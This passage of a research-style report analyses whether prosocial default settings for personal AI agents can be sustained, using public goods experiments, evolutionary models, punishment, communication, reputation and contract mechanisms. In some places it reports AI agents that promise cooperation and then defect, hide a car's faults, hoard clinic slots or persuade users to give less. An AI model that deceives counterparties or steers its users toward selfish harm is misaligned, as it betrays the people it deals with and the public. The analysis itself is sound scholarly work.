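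With this default, the share of conditional cooperators would fall past one sixth towards zero, because selfish users who switch could always exploit those who never do. Yet at least half of all agents would still cooperate, most of them owned by selfish people who never looked at the setting. A prosocial default can therefore protect considerate behaviour without protecting the values behind it. This assumes that people don't learn to change the default by watching others benefit from doing so.

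### How fast would selection work?

Ao and Wu assume only that preferences change more slowly than behaviour, and Willis and colleagues say their simulation gives no timescale either. Willis and colleagues also leave out brand loyalty, switching costs, and anything users care about besides earnings, all of which would probably slow selection.

Hendrycks points out that the speed of selection depends on generations rather than years, and that many generations of AI systems could pass within minutes. But in Ao and Wu's model, selection acts on people, who change much more slowly than software.

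Suppose that 5% of people each month compare themselves with a randomly chosen person and decide whether to adopt that person's values, using the copying rule from Willis and colleagues with Ao and Wu's payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. By a rough calculation, the share of conditional cooperators would take about 11 years to fall from 40% to 30%, and another 27 to reach 20%. It would fall halfway from 40% to one sixth in nearly 14 years, whereas covering half the distance in the earlier model of unravelling took about two and a half years at the same monthly rate.

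Selection is slow here because that copying rule is only mildly sensitive to earnings. A conditional cooperator who meets a selfish person has a 54% chance of copying them if that person earns 0.81 more, compared with 50% if both earn the same. If people were ten times as sensitive to earnings, the 54% would rise to about 83%, and the decline would start roughly eight times as fast. Companies that watch their margins closely might be that sensitive. If values instead passed only from parents to children, the first ten-point fall would happen only if success with AI agents somehow affected how many children people had, and even then it would take well over a century.

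For private users, unravelling looks like a more urgent danger than selection. But in an industry where businesses copy each other's agents every few weeks, selection could happen at least as fast as unravelling.

### Agents that always help and agents that copy

Other evolutionary models treat AI agents as additional participants and ask whether they make the humans around them more cooperative. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated players in groups of five, some of whom the researchers replaced with AI agents. The study later appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*, as reported by Kish (2026), in *Can AI make society less selfish?*

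When all the AI agents had to cooperate, total cooperation rose, but the simulated humans didn't become more willing to give. Extra generosity from AI agents benefits free riders as much as anyone, and doesn't make free riding less profitable.

In a second version, players controlled how often the agents around them cooperated. They made the agents generous but were no more willing to contribute themselves. Michigan State University's *Study asks* says that this made the situation worse, although in the paper the point at which players began to cooperate did not change. The result is also weak evidence about prosocial settings, because the agents' contributions came out of their own payoffs, so a player who made an agent generous gave up nothing and shared in the benefits.

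Players did become more cooperative in the third version, where the agents copied them. The four-player game from the start of this report, where each unit given returns 0.5 to the giver, shows why. If one of the other three copies the player, giving one unit adds two to the pot and returns 1, so giving costs nothing. If two others copy, giving is profitable. In general, if a share ρ of a player's *k* partners copy that player, giving pays when the multiplier *r* satisfies

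*r* ≥ (*k* + 1) / (ρ*k* + 1).

In a group of five where no one copies anyone else, a selfish player gives only if the pot grows at least fivefold. If half of the others copy the player, the pot needs to grow by only about two thirds.

Each agent in the simulation copies one central player, but an agent in a real group has several people it could copy. Copying makes sense in a sale between a buyer and a seller, but an agent in the clinic queue can't match its behaviour to each of the thousand patients who might benefit from a free slot.

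*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of agents in the prisoner's dilemma. Samaritan agents cooperate with everyone, while Discriminatory agents cooperate only with people who cooperate, and in the model they can recognise those people perfectly. Samaritan agents increased human cooperation more than Discriminatory agents did when earnings had little influence on whom people copied. The reverse was true when earnings had a strong influence.

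Samaritans help by setting an example that people sometimes copy, and in this model Samaritans never copy anyone. But they also reward defectors, which matters more as people pay closer attention to earnings. Booker and colleagues' equation for a very large population shows how strong this effect is when helping costs 1 and one participant in ten is a Samaritan agent. If people are very insensitive to earnings (an intensity of selection of 0.1), all the humans eventually cooperate. At an intensity of 1, only about 6% do, and at 5, fewer than one in a thousand.

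*Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the published version, adds that when people can tell AI agents from humans, cooperation is higher if they disregard how well the AI agents do. That fits the explanation, since Samaritans earn less than the defectors who exploit them, which gives anyone who checks the Samaritans' earnings a reason not to copy them.

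Selection has a similar effect in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), which separates agents that make offers from agents that receive them. Receivers did more to make the population fair. A small number of agents was enough for fairness under weak selection, but under strong selection proposers had no effect and a substantial number of receivers was needed.

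In the models of Hintze and Adami and of Booker and colleagues, no user bears the losses from an agent's generosity, so a Samaritan agent can lose every deal and still play the next round. A personal agent's owner, however, loses money when the agent does, and can change its instructions or stop using it. Samaritans could remain common in a real market if a government or a company covered their losses, or if enough owners cared about something besides earnings.

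## Can punishment or refusal to deal protect prosocial settings?

Selfish settings spread in these models largely because users who exploit others keep what they gain. Experimenters have tested what happens when other players can take away some of those gains. After each round of a public goods game, players see what everyone gave and can pay to reduce someone else's earnings, which economists call costly punishment.

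In a common version of punishment, a player pays 1 unit to remove 3 from another player. In the earlier four-player game, a free rider among three people who give everything ends with 50 units, instead of the 40 from giving everything too, and the givers end with 30 each. If each giver pays 2 units to punish the free rider, the free rider loses 18 and ends with 32, which is less than the 40 from giving, and the givers end with 28 each.

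These fines cost the group 24 units. A free rider who reforms adds 20 a round, so the group needs two rounds of better behaviour to recover the loss. Each giver is also tempted to leave the punishing to the others. If one giver pays nothing, the other two still remove 12 units, enough to make free riding unprofitable, and the giver who didn't pay ends with 30 instead of 28. Punishment is therefore a public good too, and players who care only about money should never pay for it.

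### Fines that stopped the decline

Many players pay to punish others anyway. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds in which they could fine each other and ten without fines. The groups of four, the 20 tokens and the returns were the same as in Fischbacher and Gächter's later experiment. Some students kept the same partners, while others got new ones every round. Fining someone 10% of their earnings for the round cost 1 token, and fining them 100% cost 30. The table shows average contributions.

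| | All rounds, no fines | All rounds, fines | Last round, no fines | Last round, fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with fines, 82.5% of the students with fixed partners gave everything, while 53% of the same students gave nothing in the last round without fines. When the rounds with fines came second, giving jumped in the first of them, before anyone had been fined, so the threat alone caused part of the increase.

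The students fined people who gave less than the rest of their group, with larger fines for those who gave the least. With fixed partners, 89% of the fines on people who had given less than they could led to a larger contribution in the next round. At first, the fines cost more than the groups gained from them. From the fourth round on, though, the fixed groups earned more than they did without fines, and by the last round they earned about 20% more.

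Fehr and Gächter argue that people are willing to punish because free riders make them angry. *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook summary of their 2002 experiment, describes the version in which a player pays 1 unit to take 3 from another player. Cooperation again rose over time when players could fine each other and fell when they couldn't.

In the experiment reported in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, 72% of those who could fine others did so at least once. People who gave more than their partners spent an average of 1.17 units a round on fines, compared with 0.47 for those who gave less. But in a version where contributions left the whole group worse off, fines also raised giving, from 0.7 units a round to 3.4. Users of AI agents might likewise use punishment to enforce a setting that looks considerate but helps nobody.

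### Fines on generous people, and revenge

In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported widely varying results from the same kind of game, played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. In Melbourne, the option to fine raised average giving from 4.9 tokens to 14.1. In Athens, giving averaged 6.4 tokens without fines and 5.7 with them. Fines made no statistically significant difference in five of the cities.

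In some cities, students fined people who had given as much as they had, or more, about as heavily as they fined free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter call this antisocial punishment, and people gave less in cities with more of it. Revenge explains part of it, since people fined in one round were more likely to fine generous players in the next. Some may also have resented generous players for making them look bad. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. In a marketplace where agents trade across borders, users might not all punish the same people.

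Players in these experiments didn't learn who had fined them, so they could only guess whom to fine in return. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players fine whoever had fined them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they would have without fines. According to an early draft, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, giving fell about as fast as it did without punishment.

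Fines can lose their connection to the original offence when people have more chances to retaliate. *I Dare You to Punish Me* describes a game with several rounds of fines after each contribution. In the first of these rounds, contributors spent the most on fining people who hadn't contributed. In later rounds, spending on fines no longer depended on who had contributed, and people responded more to provocation.

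Retaliation is a realistic problem for agents that trade. A buyer who posts a bad review of a car dealer may get a bad rating in return, and an agent could post that rating within seconds, without its owner feeling angry. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* mentions Wikipedia's editing programs, some of which got into long conflicts.

### When fines make a group richer

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gains from fines exceed their cost after a few rounds, as the Zurich results might suggest. With 7,100 people in 360 versions of the game, they varied 14 features at once, such as group size, the number of rounds and the price of a fine, and ran each combination with and without punishment.

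In the first wave, fines raised contributions from 73% of the endowment to 80%, but lowered welfare from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody gives and 1 is what it earns if everybody gives everything. The extra contributions alone would have added about 0.07, so the fines and the cost of imposing them must have taken away roughly 0.15, about twice that gain. Unlike the Zurich groups, these groups gave generously without fines, so there was less room for punishment to raise contributions.

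The effect of fines varied widely around the average. In a second wave, with 20 new combinations of features, fines raised welfare from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best case and cut it from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst. Whether players could talk to each other was by far the best predictor of whether fines helped or hurt, and longer games helped only if players could talk. Fines also tended to work better when players couldn't see what others had earned. The price and size of a fine had almost no predictive value, though one would expect them to matter most.

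In some versions of the game, everyone's money started in the common pot by default, and players had to withdraw what they wanted to keep. This made fines more effective when players could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to withdraw all or nothing. If that carries over to AI agents, fines would work better with a prosocial default that users can adjust by degrees than with one they can only switch off.

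Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of the second wave. None of them did better than a statistical model fitted to the first wave, and on average the academics were no more accurate than the public. So we shouldn't be very confident about how fines would affect users of AI agents, whom the experiment didn't include.

### Walking away

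Refusing to deal with someone costs less than fining them and may even save money. *Reciprocity and exclusion in informal financial institutions* reports an experiment based on savings groups, in which members take turns receiving money from the others. The average contribution rate was only 4% towards members who had failed to contribute, compared with at least 33% towards everyone else. Adding a rule that banned payments to such members didn't significantly raise contributions, apparently because people were already withholding their money.

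People can also leave a group that tolerates free riders. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had players choose, before each round, between a group whose members could fine and reward each other and a group without sanctions. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end nearly everyone did, and they contributed almost everything they had to the group, while contributions in the other group had collapsed. Players could see how both groups were doing, but users choosing between two marketplaces for AI agents might not be able to.

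A player can also drop one partner at a time. In an experiment that David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis published in 2011, people in a network chose whether to help their neighbours. Cooperation declined when they could never or only rarely change neighbours. It held steady when they could often cut ties with people who didn't help and form new ones with people who did.

Whether an agent gains by refusing a ruthless partner depends on how hard it is to find a better one. In the earlier bargaining game, two fair agents get 50 each, two ruthless agents get 30 each, and when a fair agent deals with a ruthless one, the fair agent gets 20 and the ruthless one gets 70. Suppose that each meeting with a potential partner reduces an agent's payoff by 6, that agents can see each other's settings before they deal, and that newcomers keep the mix at half fair and half ruthless. If everyone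 accepts the first partner they meet, fair agents earn their users 29 on average and ruthless agents earn 44. If fair agents turn the ruthless ones down, everyone needs two meetings on average to make a deal, so fair agents earn 38 on average and ruthless ones earn 18.

Refusal can protect a prosocial setting that is already common, but it won't restore one that most users have abandoned, because fair agents then struggle to find each other. If only one agent in five is fair, a fair agent needs five meetings on average to find another. Those meetings take 30 from its payoff and leave 20, which is no better than accepting a ruthless partner immediately. In Ao and Wu's model with a right to refuse, considerate users could similarly end up turning down most deals and earning less than selfish ones.

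### Blame when an AI is involved

People may punish someone less for damage done by their AI. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites an experiment by Bigman and others in which discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a human. If people pay to fine others because they are angry, they may fine an agent's owner less than they would fine someone who did the same thing in person.

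Leib and colleagues tested how advice affects punishment. Decision-makers could take 100 points for themselves, or take 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 recommending one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned what was recommended, if anything, and what the decision-maker chose. They could spend up to 20 points on punishment, and the decision-maker lost three points for each point spent.

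| Advice before the selfish choice | From a human: points spent on punishment | From an AI: points spent on punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Without any advice, people spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing the selfish choice. Selfish advice reduced this punishment by about 20%, whether it came from a person or an AI. People held decision-makers more responsible when they had followed selfish advice from an AI rather than a human, but didn't punish them more.

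A default setting works a bit like advice from the company that chose it. If people judge the two alike, they will punish users who keep a selfish default less harshly than users who chose the same setting themselves. They will punish users who switch off a prosocial default more harshly, by about 13% if the effect is as large as in this experiment. This gives developers another reason to care about defaults, though a user who never looked at the settings differs from someone who read the advice and agreed with it.

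The fines were also too small to remove the incentive to be selfish. The selfish choice earned 40 points more than the generous one. Without advice, it drew about 16 points in fines, while the generous choice drew about 6 because some people punished that too. About four such evaluators would have had to judge each decision to cancel out the selfish choice's advantage.

In a public goods game with nearly 2,000 participants, Kinga Makovi and colleagues (2025) found that fines or rewards alone made people more cooperative with partners they believed were machines. People still cooperated less with these partners than with partners they believed were human, and the gap closed only when fines and rewards were combined.

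But holding users accountable for what their agents do requires people to know when they are dealing with an agent, and knowing this can make them less cooperative. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma, run by Ishowo-Oloko and others, in which programs were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate. The advantage disappeared when the partners learned they were playing with a program.

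### Settings that other people could punish

The people who fined selfish decision-makers in these experiments knew what each person had done, and the fines always came out of the selfish person's earnings. Neither is guaranteed when someone chooses a selfish AI setting. Somebody has to notice the setting or its effects, trace them to a user and have a way to penalize that user. The table applies these conditions to some selfish settings.

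| What the agent does | Who finds out | Who can make the user pay |
|---|---|---|
| Haggles ruthlessly | The other side, during the deal | The other side, by walking away |
| Hides a dealer's faulty clutch | The buyer, when it fails | The buyer, and anyone who reads the reviews |
| Hides a private seller's faulty clutch | The buyer, when it fails | A court, if the buyer can find the seller |
| Holds four clinic slots | The clinic | The clinic, by cancelling bookings |
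| Protects a car's passenger at pedestrians' expense | Investigators, after a crash | A court or an insurer |

Ordinary users can deal with the first two themselves. The private seller won't sell another car for years, so a bad review would do them little harm. Nobody can shun the owner of the self-driving car before a crash, because the setting has no visible effect until then.

Tracing an effect to a user doesn't prove that the user chose it. The agent may have made a mistake or followed a default its owner never saw. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, Grok gave away nearly everything after being told to look after only itself, and agents can presumably fail in the opposite direction too. Suppose all the cars in a market have faults, one seller in five tells an agent to hide them, and agents told to disclose them forget one time in ten. About 29% of the sellers whose agents kept quiet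 are then honest. If fines reduce the share of dishonest sellers to one in twenty, that figure rises to 66%, so a larger share of the fines falls on honest sellers.

One solution is to penalise the result regardless of the setting. A dealer who must pay for the repair, whatever the agent's instructions, has a reason to choose an agent that reliably mentions faults. This is harsh on a dealer whose agent made an honest mistake, but the buyer doesn't have to prove what the dealer told the agent.

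Users can also escape a penalty by opening a new account under another name. In the bargaining game, pressing every advantage earns up to 20 more per deal than dealing fairly. If one such deal in ten leads to a ban, replacing the account must cost at least 200 for the ban to deter ruthless users. Most online accounts are free, but losing years of good reviews might cost a dealer that much.

The clinic can punish a hoarder, although the other patients in the queue can't. It knows each patient's name and can limit everyone to one booking at a time. It has its own reason to do so, since a slot that an agent releases too late may stay empty.

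## Can communication, visible settings and conditional agreements protect them?

Alsobay and colleagues found that fines helped most in groups whose members could talk to each other, and talking often helps without fines too. In most of the experiments described so far, players chose in silence. When players can discuss the game first, cooperation usually rises a lot, although nobody can enforce what they agree. Economists call this "cheap talk" because promises cost nothing to make. A player who cares only about money should ignore it.

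### How much talking helps

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person in a group that talks is more cooperative than about 84% of people in silent groups. Face-to-face discussion had a larger effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46). The other standard review is David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995). *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) put the average increase in cooperation in this literature at about 40 percentage points. A later meta-analysis, *Institutions and cooperation*, compared nine features of social dilemmas using six decades of research and found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation the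 most.

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested talk alone, fines alone and the two together in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). Eight people each divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and a shared resource that paid less per token as people put more in. Cooperating meant holding back, as it does in the clinic queue. According to Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), self-interested players were predicted to put a total of 64 tokens into the resource, although the group would have earned most with 36.

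The next table shows what groups earned when each player had 25 tokens. The figures come from Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (reposted in 2020) and her Nobel lecture.

| What players could do | Share of the maximum earned | After the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | |
| Fine each other | 39% | No net gain |
| Talk before every round | 62% | |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 69% |
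| Agree on their own limits and fines | 93% | 90% |

When players had only 10 tokens each, which limited how much they could overuse the resource, talking raised groups from 37% of the maximum to nearly 100%. They broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions. Players saw the group's total but not who had exceeded the limit, so they scolded the unknown culprit. A remark like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make that person keep to the agreement again.

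The last row of the table comes from only four groups. Two other groups had the same opportunity but didn't agree on rules. They earned 56% of the maximum, and their members defected 42% of the time. Groups that agree may be more cooperative to begin with, so the rules probably explain only part of the difference.

### Promises, and knowing whom to trust

Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five reasons talking might help, which could all be true at once. Talking might give people a shared identity, help them understand the game, show them who is likely to cooperate, let them exchange promises, or create norms. Researchers have tried to separate these effects.

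In the experiment by He and colleagues, face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute about 41 of those points (74%) to people working out whether their partner would cooperate and acting accordingly. Promises had a smaller effect. Shared identity also seems to be a smaller factor, since *Encouraging cooperation* found that sorting people into groups alone had a real but relatively weak effect.

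*Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) reached a different conclusion with 216 villagers in Namibia. The villagers played the four-player game from the start of this report once, with 10 coins each. Those who didn't talk beforehand gave 3.31 coins on average, those who discussed farming before hearing about the game gave 4.14, and those who discussed the game itself gave 5.46. Discussing the game improved people's understanding of it, but this didn't explain the extra giving. The discussion also barely changed what they expected from each other. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that people gave more because they felt bound by what they had said.

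The two results may be compatible. Most of the villagers already knew each other, so a conversation could reveal little about whom to trust. Both kinds of talk worked mainly among people who weren't close.

Millions of users can't meet before their agents do business, though the agents can exchange messages. Hoenow and Pourviseh cite several experiments in which players could only announce how much they intended to give. None found an increase in giving, and in one the announcements lowered it. An agent that opens with "I intend to deal fairly" is making a similar announcement. Its owner may also feel less bound by a promise that a program made, and the program won't be embarrassed when someone insults it. The selfish GPT-4 agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment often agreed to cooperate and then defected.

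### An AI that argues for cooperation

Agents could also talk to their owners. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,283 people, who played a five-round collective-risk game in groups of about five. In each round every player received 10 tokens, and the group needed to contribute an average of 6 per player. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone would lose the tokens they had kept that round.

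Some players simply chose a contribution. Others made a provisional choice, then read a fixed message or chatted with an AI for at least 30 seconds before making a final one. The AI argued for giving either more or less. In half of the AI groups, it also tailored its arguments to the player's social value orientation, appealing to duty when a player cared about others and describing giving as insurance when a player cared mostly about themselves.

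| What players met | Average contribution | Rounds in which the group reached the target (of 5) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

In the first round, the tailored cooperative AI raised contributions more than the general one, which did better than the fixed message. These gains then faded, even though the AI kept arguing for cooperation every round and people kept replying. The selfish AI's effect was larger and lasted the whole game.

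Møller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation. They may be right, but the game also favoured the selfish AI. Players who met no AI already gave slightly more than the 6 tokens needed, so most extra giving was wasted. Anyone who saw their group overshoot had a good reason to give less. The selfish AI also asked for a larger change, suggesting that players give two or three fewer tokens, while the cooperative one typically suggested giving one more.

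The cooperative AI provided little of what makes human discussion effective. Each player talked only to an AI, so nobody received a promise from another player or learned whom to trust.

The selfish advice also hurt the people who took it. Players with the tailored selfish AI earned 28% less than those without one, because everyone in their group got the same advice. A personal agent that keeps urging its owner to get a better deal could do similar damage if millions of people used it.

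### Publishing other people's settings

If talking works largely by letting people learn who will cooperate, a company could try to get the same effect by publishing how many users have chosen prosocial settings. The number would reassure conditional cooperators if most users had chosen them and discourage them if most hadn't.

Users' prior beliefs matter as much as the figure itself. People in the 125-country experiment underestimated how cooperative others were, so learning the truth should encourage people like them. The Zurich students, by contrast, usually expected more from each other than they got, and learning the truth lowered their expectations.

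The same statistic can help at first and do harm later. Suppose that prosocial behaviour in the decay model starts at 0.70, that 5% of users revise their setting each month, and that without a published figure they would always guess that the average is 0.50. Publishing the true average slows the decline until the average drops below 0.50, after about two years, and the figure starts to discourage people. After a little over three years, prosocial behaviour is lower than it would have been if the company had published nothing, and the average ends at 0.22 instead of 0.37. If the company stopped publishing once the figure looked bad, users would probably suspect something worse.

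Publishing the share of users who have a setting helps more when the setting has a tipping point, such as dealing only with agents that show an identity card. If the share is above that point, an accurate figure gives even selfish users a reason to keep the setting.

### What an agent can prove about itself

People can learn little from a population average about the agent on the other side of a deal. Information about that agent would be more useful, but in Ao and Wu's model it also lets selfish users identify whom they can exploit.

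An Agent Card under the Agent2Agent protocol shows some of this, but Ao and Wu note that the card doesn't certify any limits on the agent's behaviour. A car buyer's agent could learn from the card which company provides the seller's agent and what that agent can do, but not whether the seller has told it not to mention the clutch.

Even without a card, a buyer's agent might guess which model it is dealing with. Ao and Wu cite studies that found different AI systems leave recognisable stylistic traces in their writing. But sellers using the same model can give it opposite instructions, so recognising the model doesn't reveal the setting.

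Someone would therefore have to vouch for the instructions. The seller could show them to the buyer, but might change them afterward or show a different set from the one in use. The company that runs the agent could vouch for them more reliably, because it could confirm that a fair-dealing setting is on and that the seller can't switch it off before the sale is complete. The seller would then be committed to the setting, at least for that sale. But buyers would have to trust the company, which might not want to tell them that its customers bargain hard.

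Even if an agent's setting is proven, the agent may not behave accordingly. Grok, for example, was generous when instructed to be selfish. A buyer might learn more from an agent's record in earlier sales, if it has one.

### Agents that read each other's instructions

A user's fair agent could still meet a ruthless one, so the user might prefer the instruction "deal fairly if the other agent does". But if both agents have this instruction, each seems to need the other's decision before it can make its own. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way around this problem. As Ao and Wu explain, players submit programs that can read each other before they act.

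Take the earlier bargaining game, in which two fair agents earn their users 50 each, two ruthless ones earn 30 each, and a ruthless agent that meets a fair one gets 70 and leaves it 20. Suppose both users submit this program:

> If the other program's text is identical to mine, deal fairly. Otherwise, press every advantage.

Each program checks that the two texts match and then deals fairly, so both users get 50. Neither program has to predict what the other will do, because comparing texts doesn't require running them. If one user submits anything else, the other user's program presses, and the user who switched gets at most 30. Neither user can gain by changing programs, so this is a program equilibrium. It works even if both users are entirely selfish and will never meet again.

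The match fails if the programs differ by even one comma, so two fair programs from different companies would treat each other ruthlessly. A program could instead run a copy of the other to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and the process never ends.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. Suppose each program deals fairly without checking 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other and copies what it does. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average, with a program that deals fairly, and every program before it copies that. A program that always presses gets 70 from this one 5% of the time and 30 otherwise, or 32 on average, much less than 50. Ao and Wu cite work by Cooper and others from 2025 that develops more robust programs of this type.

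These programs don't settle how to divide the gains. A user could submit a program that presses in one deal out of four and deals fairly in the rest, but only with programs that accept this. The other user would average 42.5 by accepting, compared with 30 by refusing, while the first user would average 55. The race to pick the toughest agent, which Hadfield and Koh warned about, could therefore continue as a race to set the toughest conditions.

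A language model is also harder to read than a ten-line program. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers as well as its written instructions, so two agents with identical instructions could still act differently.

### Mediators and contracts

A third party that both sides trust can make the same conditional promise without either agent having to read the other. Suppose users can let a mediator play the bargaining game for them under a published rule. The mediator deals fairly if both users choose it, and presses for its user if only one does. Choosing the mediator never earns a user less than pressing. It earns 50 instead of 30 if the other user also chooses it, and the same as pressing if the other user doesn't.

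A contract changes the payoffs instead. If both users agree that anyone whose agent is ruthless toward a fair agent must pay the other side 25, the ruthless agent's 70 falls to 45 and the fair agent's 20 rises to 45. Dealing fairly is then the better choice whatever the other side does, since it earns 50 rather than 45 against a fair agent and 45 rather than 30 against a ruthless one.

*CoopEval* found that recent models nearly always defected when they played once. It also compared these two mechanisms with repeated play and with reputation. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus at the other's expense.

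With repetition, agents kept the same partners, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. With reputation, agents changed partners each round and saw the new partner's recent record. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a rule, the agents voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

The next table gives the average payoff across the four games, on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that scored better became more common.

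| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection reduced cooperation when no mechanism supported it, as in Ao and Wu's model, but brought almost full cooperation when there was repetition, mediation or contracts. These mechanisms reward cooperation, so models that don't use them lose out. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to hand its decision to a mediator when doing so would have benefited it.

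All of these models were instructed to be selfish. Mediators and contracts therefore make prosocial settings unnecessary more than they protect them, since an agent on a selfish setting will also cooperate. In the car sale, the buyer and seller could write liability for hidden faults into their deal, if someone would enforce it.

Reputation did worst, which is worrying because it is the mechanism best suited to a market of strangers. In theory, it can support full cooperation if agents see enough of each other's history and are likely to play again. But the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, and they did worse when they saw more history. Good reviews may therefore protect a considerate agent less when the buyers are also agents.

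The games had at most three players. Mediators were harder to design even with three, and letting the proposed mediator act for a player was less often a sensible choice in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma. The mechanisms also need every player to agree on the same mediator or contract, which is much harder with a thousand patients in a queue.

### Pledges that depend on how many others join

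For larger groups, a user could say, "I'll choose the prosocial setting if 60% of users do." In 2022 Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Reischmann and Andis Sofianos published a mechanism of this type for public goods games. Each player offers to give a certain amount if the group gives at least a certain total, and only players whose conditions are met have to contribute. Players can make offers that never leave them worse off than if nobody had given. In laboratory tests, groups using the mechanism gave more than groups making ordinary contributions.

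Conditional offers remove the dilemma in the four-player game where each player starts with 20 units. If each player offers to give 20 provided that all four do, everyone ends with 40. If anyone refuses, nobody gives and everyone ends with 20, so even a free rider does best to join.

A thousand people can't insist on unanimity, because a single holdout would stop everyone. Suppose the pot still doubles and each person can give 20 units or nothing. If 600 people give, they each end with 24, more than the 20 they would have if nobody gave, and the other 400 end with 44. Givers come out ahead only if more than half of the population joins, so requiring 60% is fairly safe. But a selfish user would join only if exactly 599 others had, since otherwise they would lose almost 20 units without affecting whether the agreement takes effect. The agreement therefore depends on conditional cooperators,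 and only a rule imposed on everyone would bind the rest.

Conditional cooperators might be enough to sustain an agreement. In the decay model, 10% of users always cooperate and another 60% do so if others do. If all of them pledge, the agreement takes effect with 70% of users and cooperation can stay at that level, whereas without an agreement it would decay to 22%. Counting pledges also has an advantage over publishing current settings, because the count includes people who are willing to cooperate but have given up. Publishing the current number when only 10% of users cooperate would discourage the others, even though a count of pledges could show that 70% would like to cooperate.

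The same rule makes the agreement fragile. If one in five conditional cooperators never gets round to pledging, the total is 58% and the agreement never starts. Once started, it would stop abruptly if enough people left. Only the 10% who cooperate unconditionally would then be sure to continue, so cooperation could fall further in a day than it otherwise would have in years. Letting people choose different thresholds would reduce this risk, because a few departures would release only the users with the highest thresholds.

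Someone also has to count the pledges honestly. A company can count its own users' settings and switch them all on together, but patients at one clinic will have agents from several companies. Each company would have to trust the others' totals. A company that exaggerated its total could get its rivals' customers to give up their extra slots while its own customers kept theirs.

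## Should some settings be fixed for everyone?

Unlike a pledge, which binds only the people who make it, a minimum standard that no user can switch off binds everyone. Gogoll and Müller wanted a mandatory setting for self-driving cars because they expected owners to choose selfishly. AI developers already impose a minimum standard, but it is too low to stop an agent from hoarding clinic slots.

Suppose that in the four-player game where everyone starts with 20 units, each player must give at least 10. If three players give everything and the fourth gives the minimum, the three end with 35 each and the fourth with 45. Without the minimum, the fourth could give nothing and end with 50, leaving the others with 30 each. The minimum therefore reduces both what a free rider gains and what generous players lose. If the minimum is 20, nobody has a choice and everyone ends with 40.

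A floor can also change what people want. Some patients may tell their agents to hold four slots only because they assume everyone else's agent does. If no agent can hold more than one, these patients no longer need extra slots to protect themselves.

### A vote that bound everyone

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested a binding rule on a shared pool of 100 units. Groups of five, called generations, used the pool one after another, and each member could take up to 20 units. The pool refilled for the next generation if the current one took 50 units or less in total, and otherwise stayed empty for good. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another. Later generations couldn't reward earlier ones for restraint.

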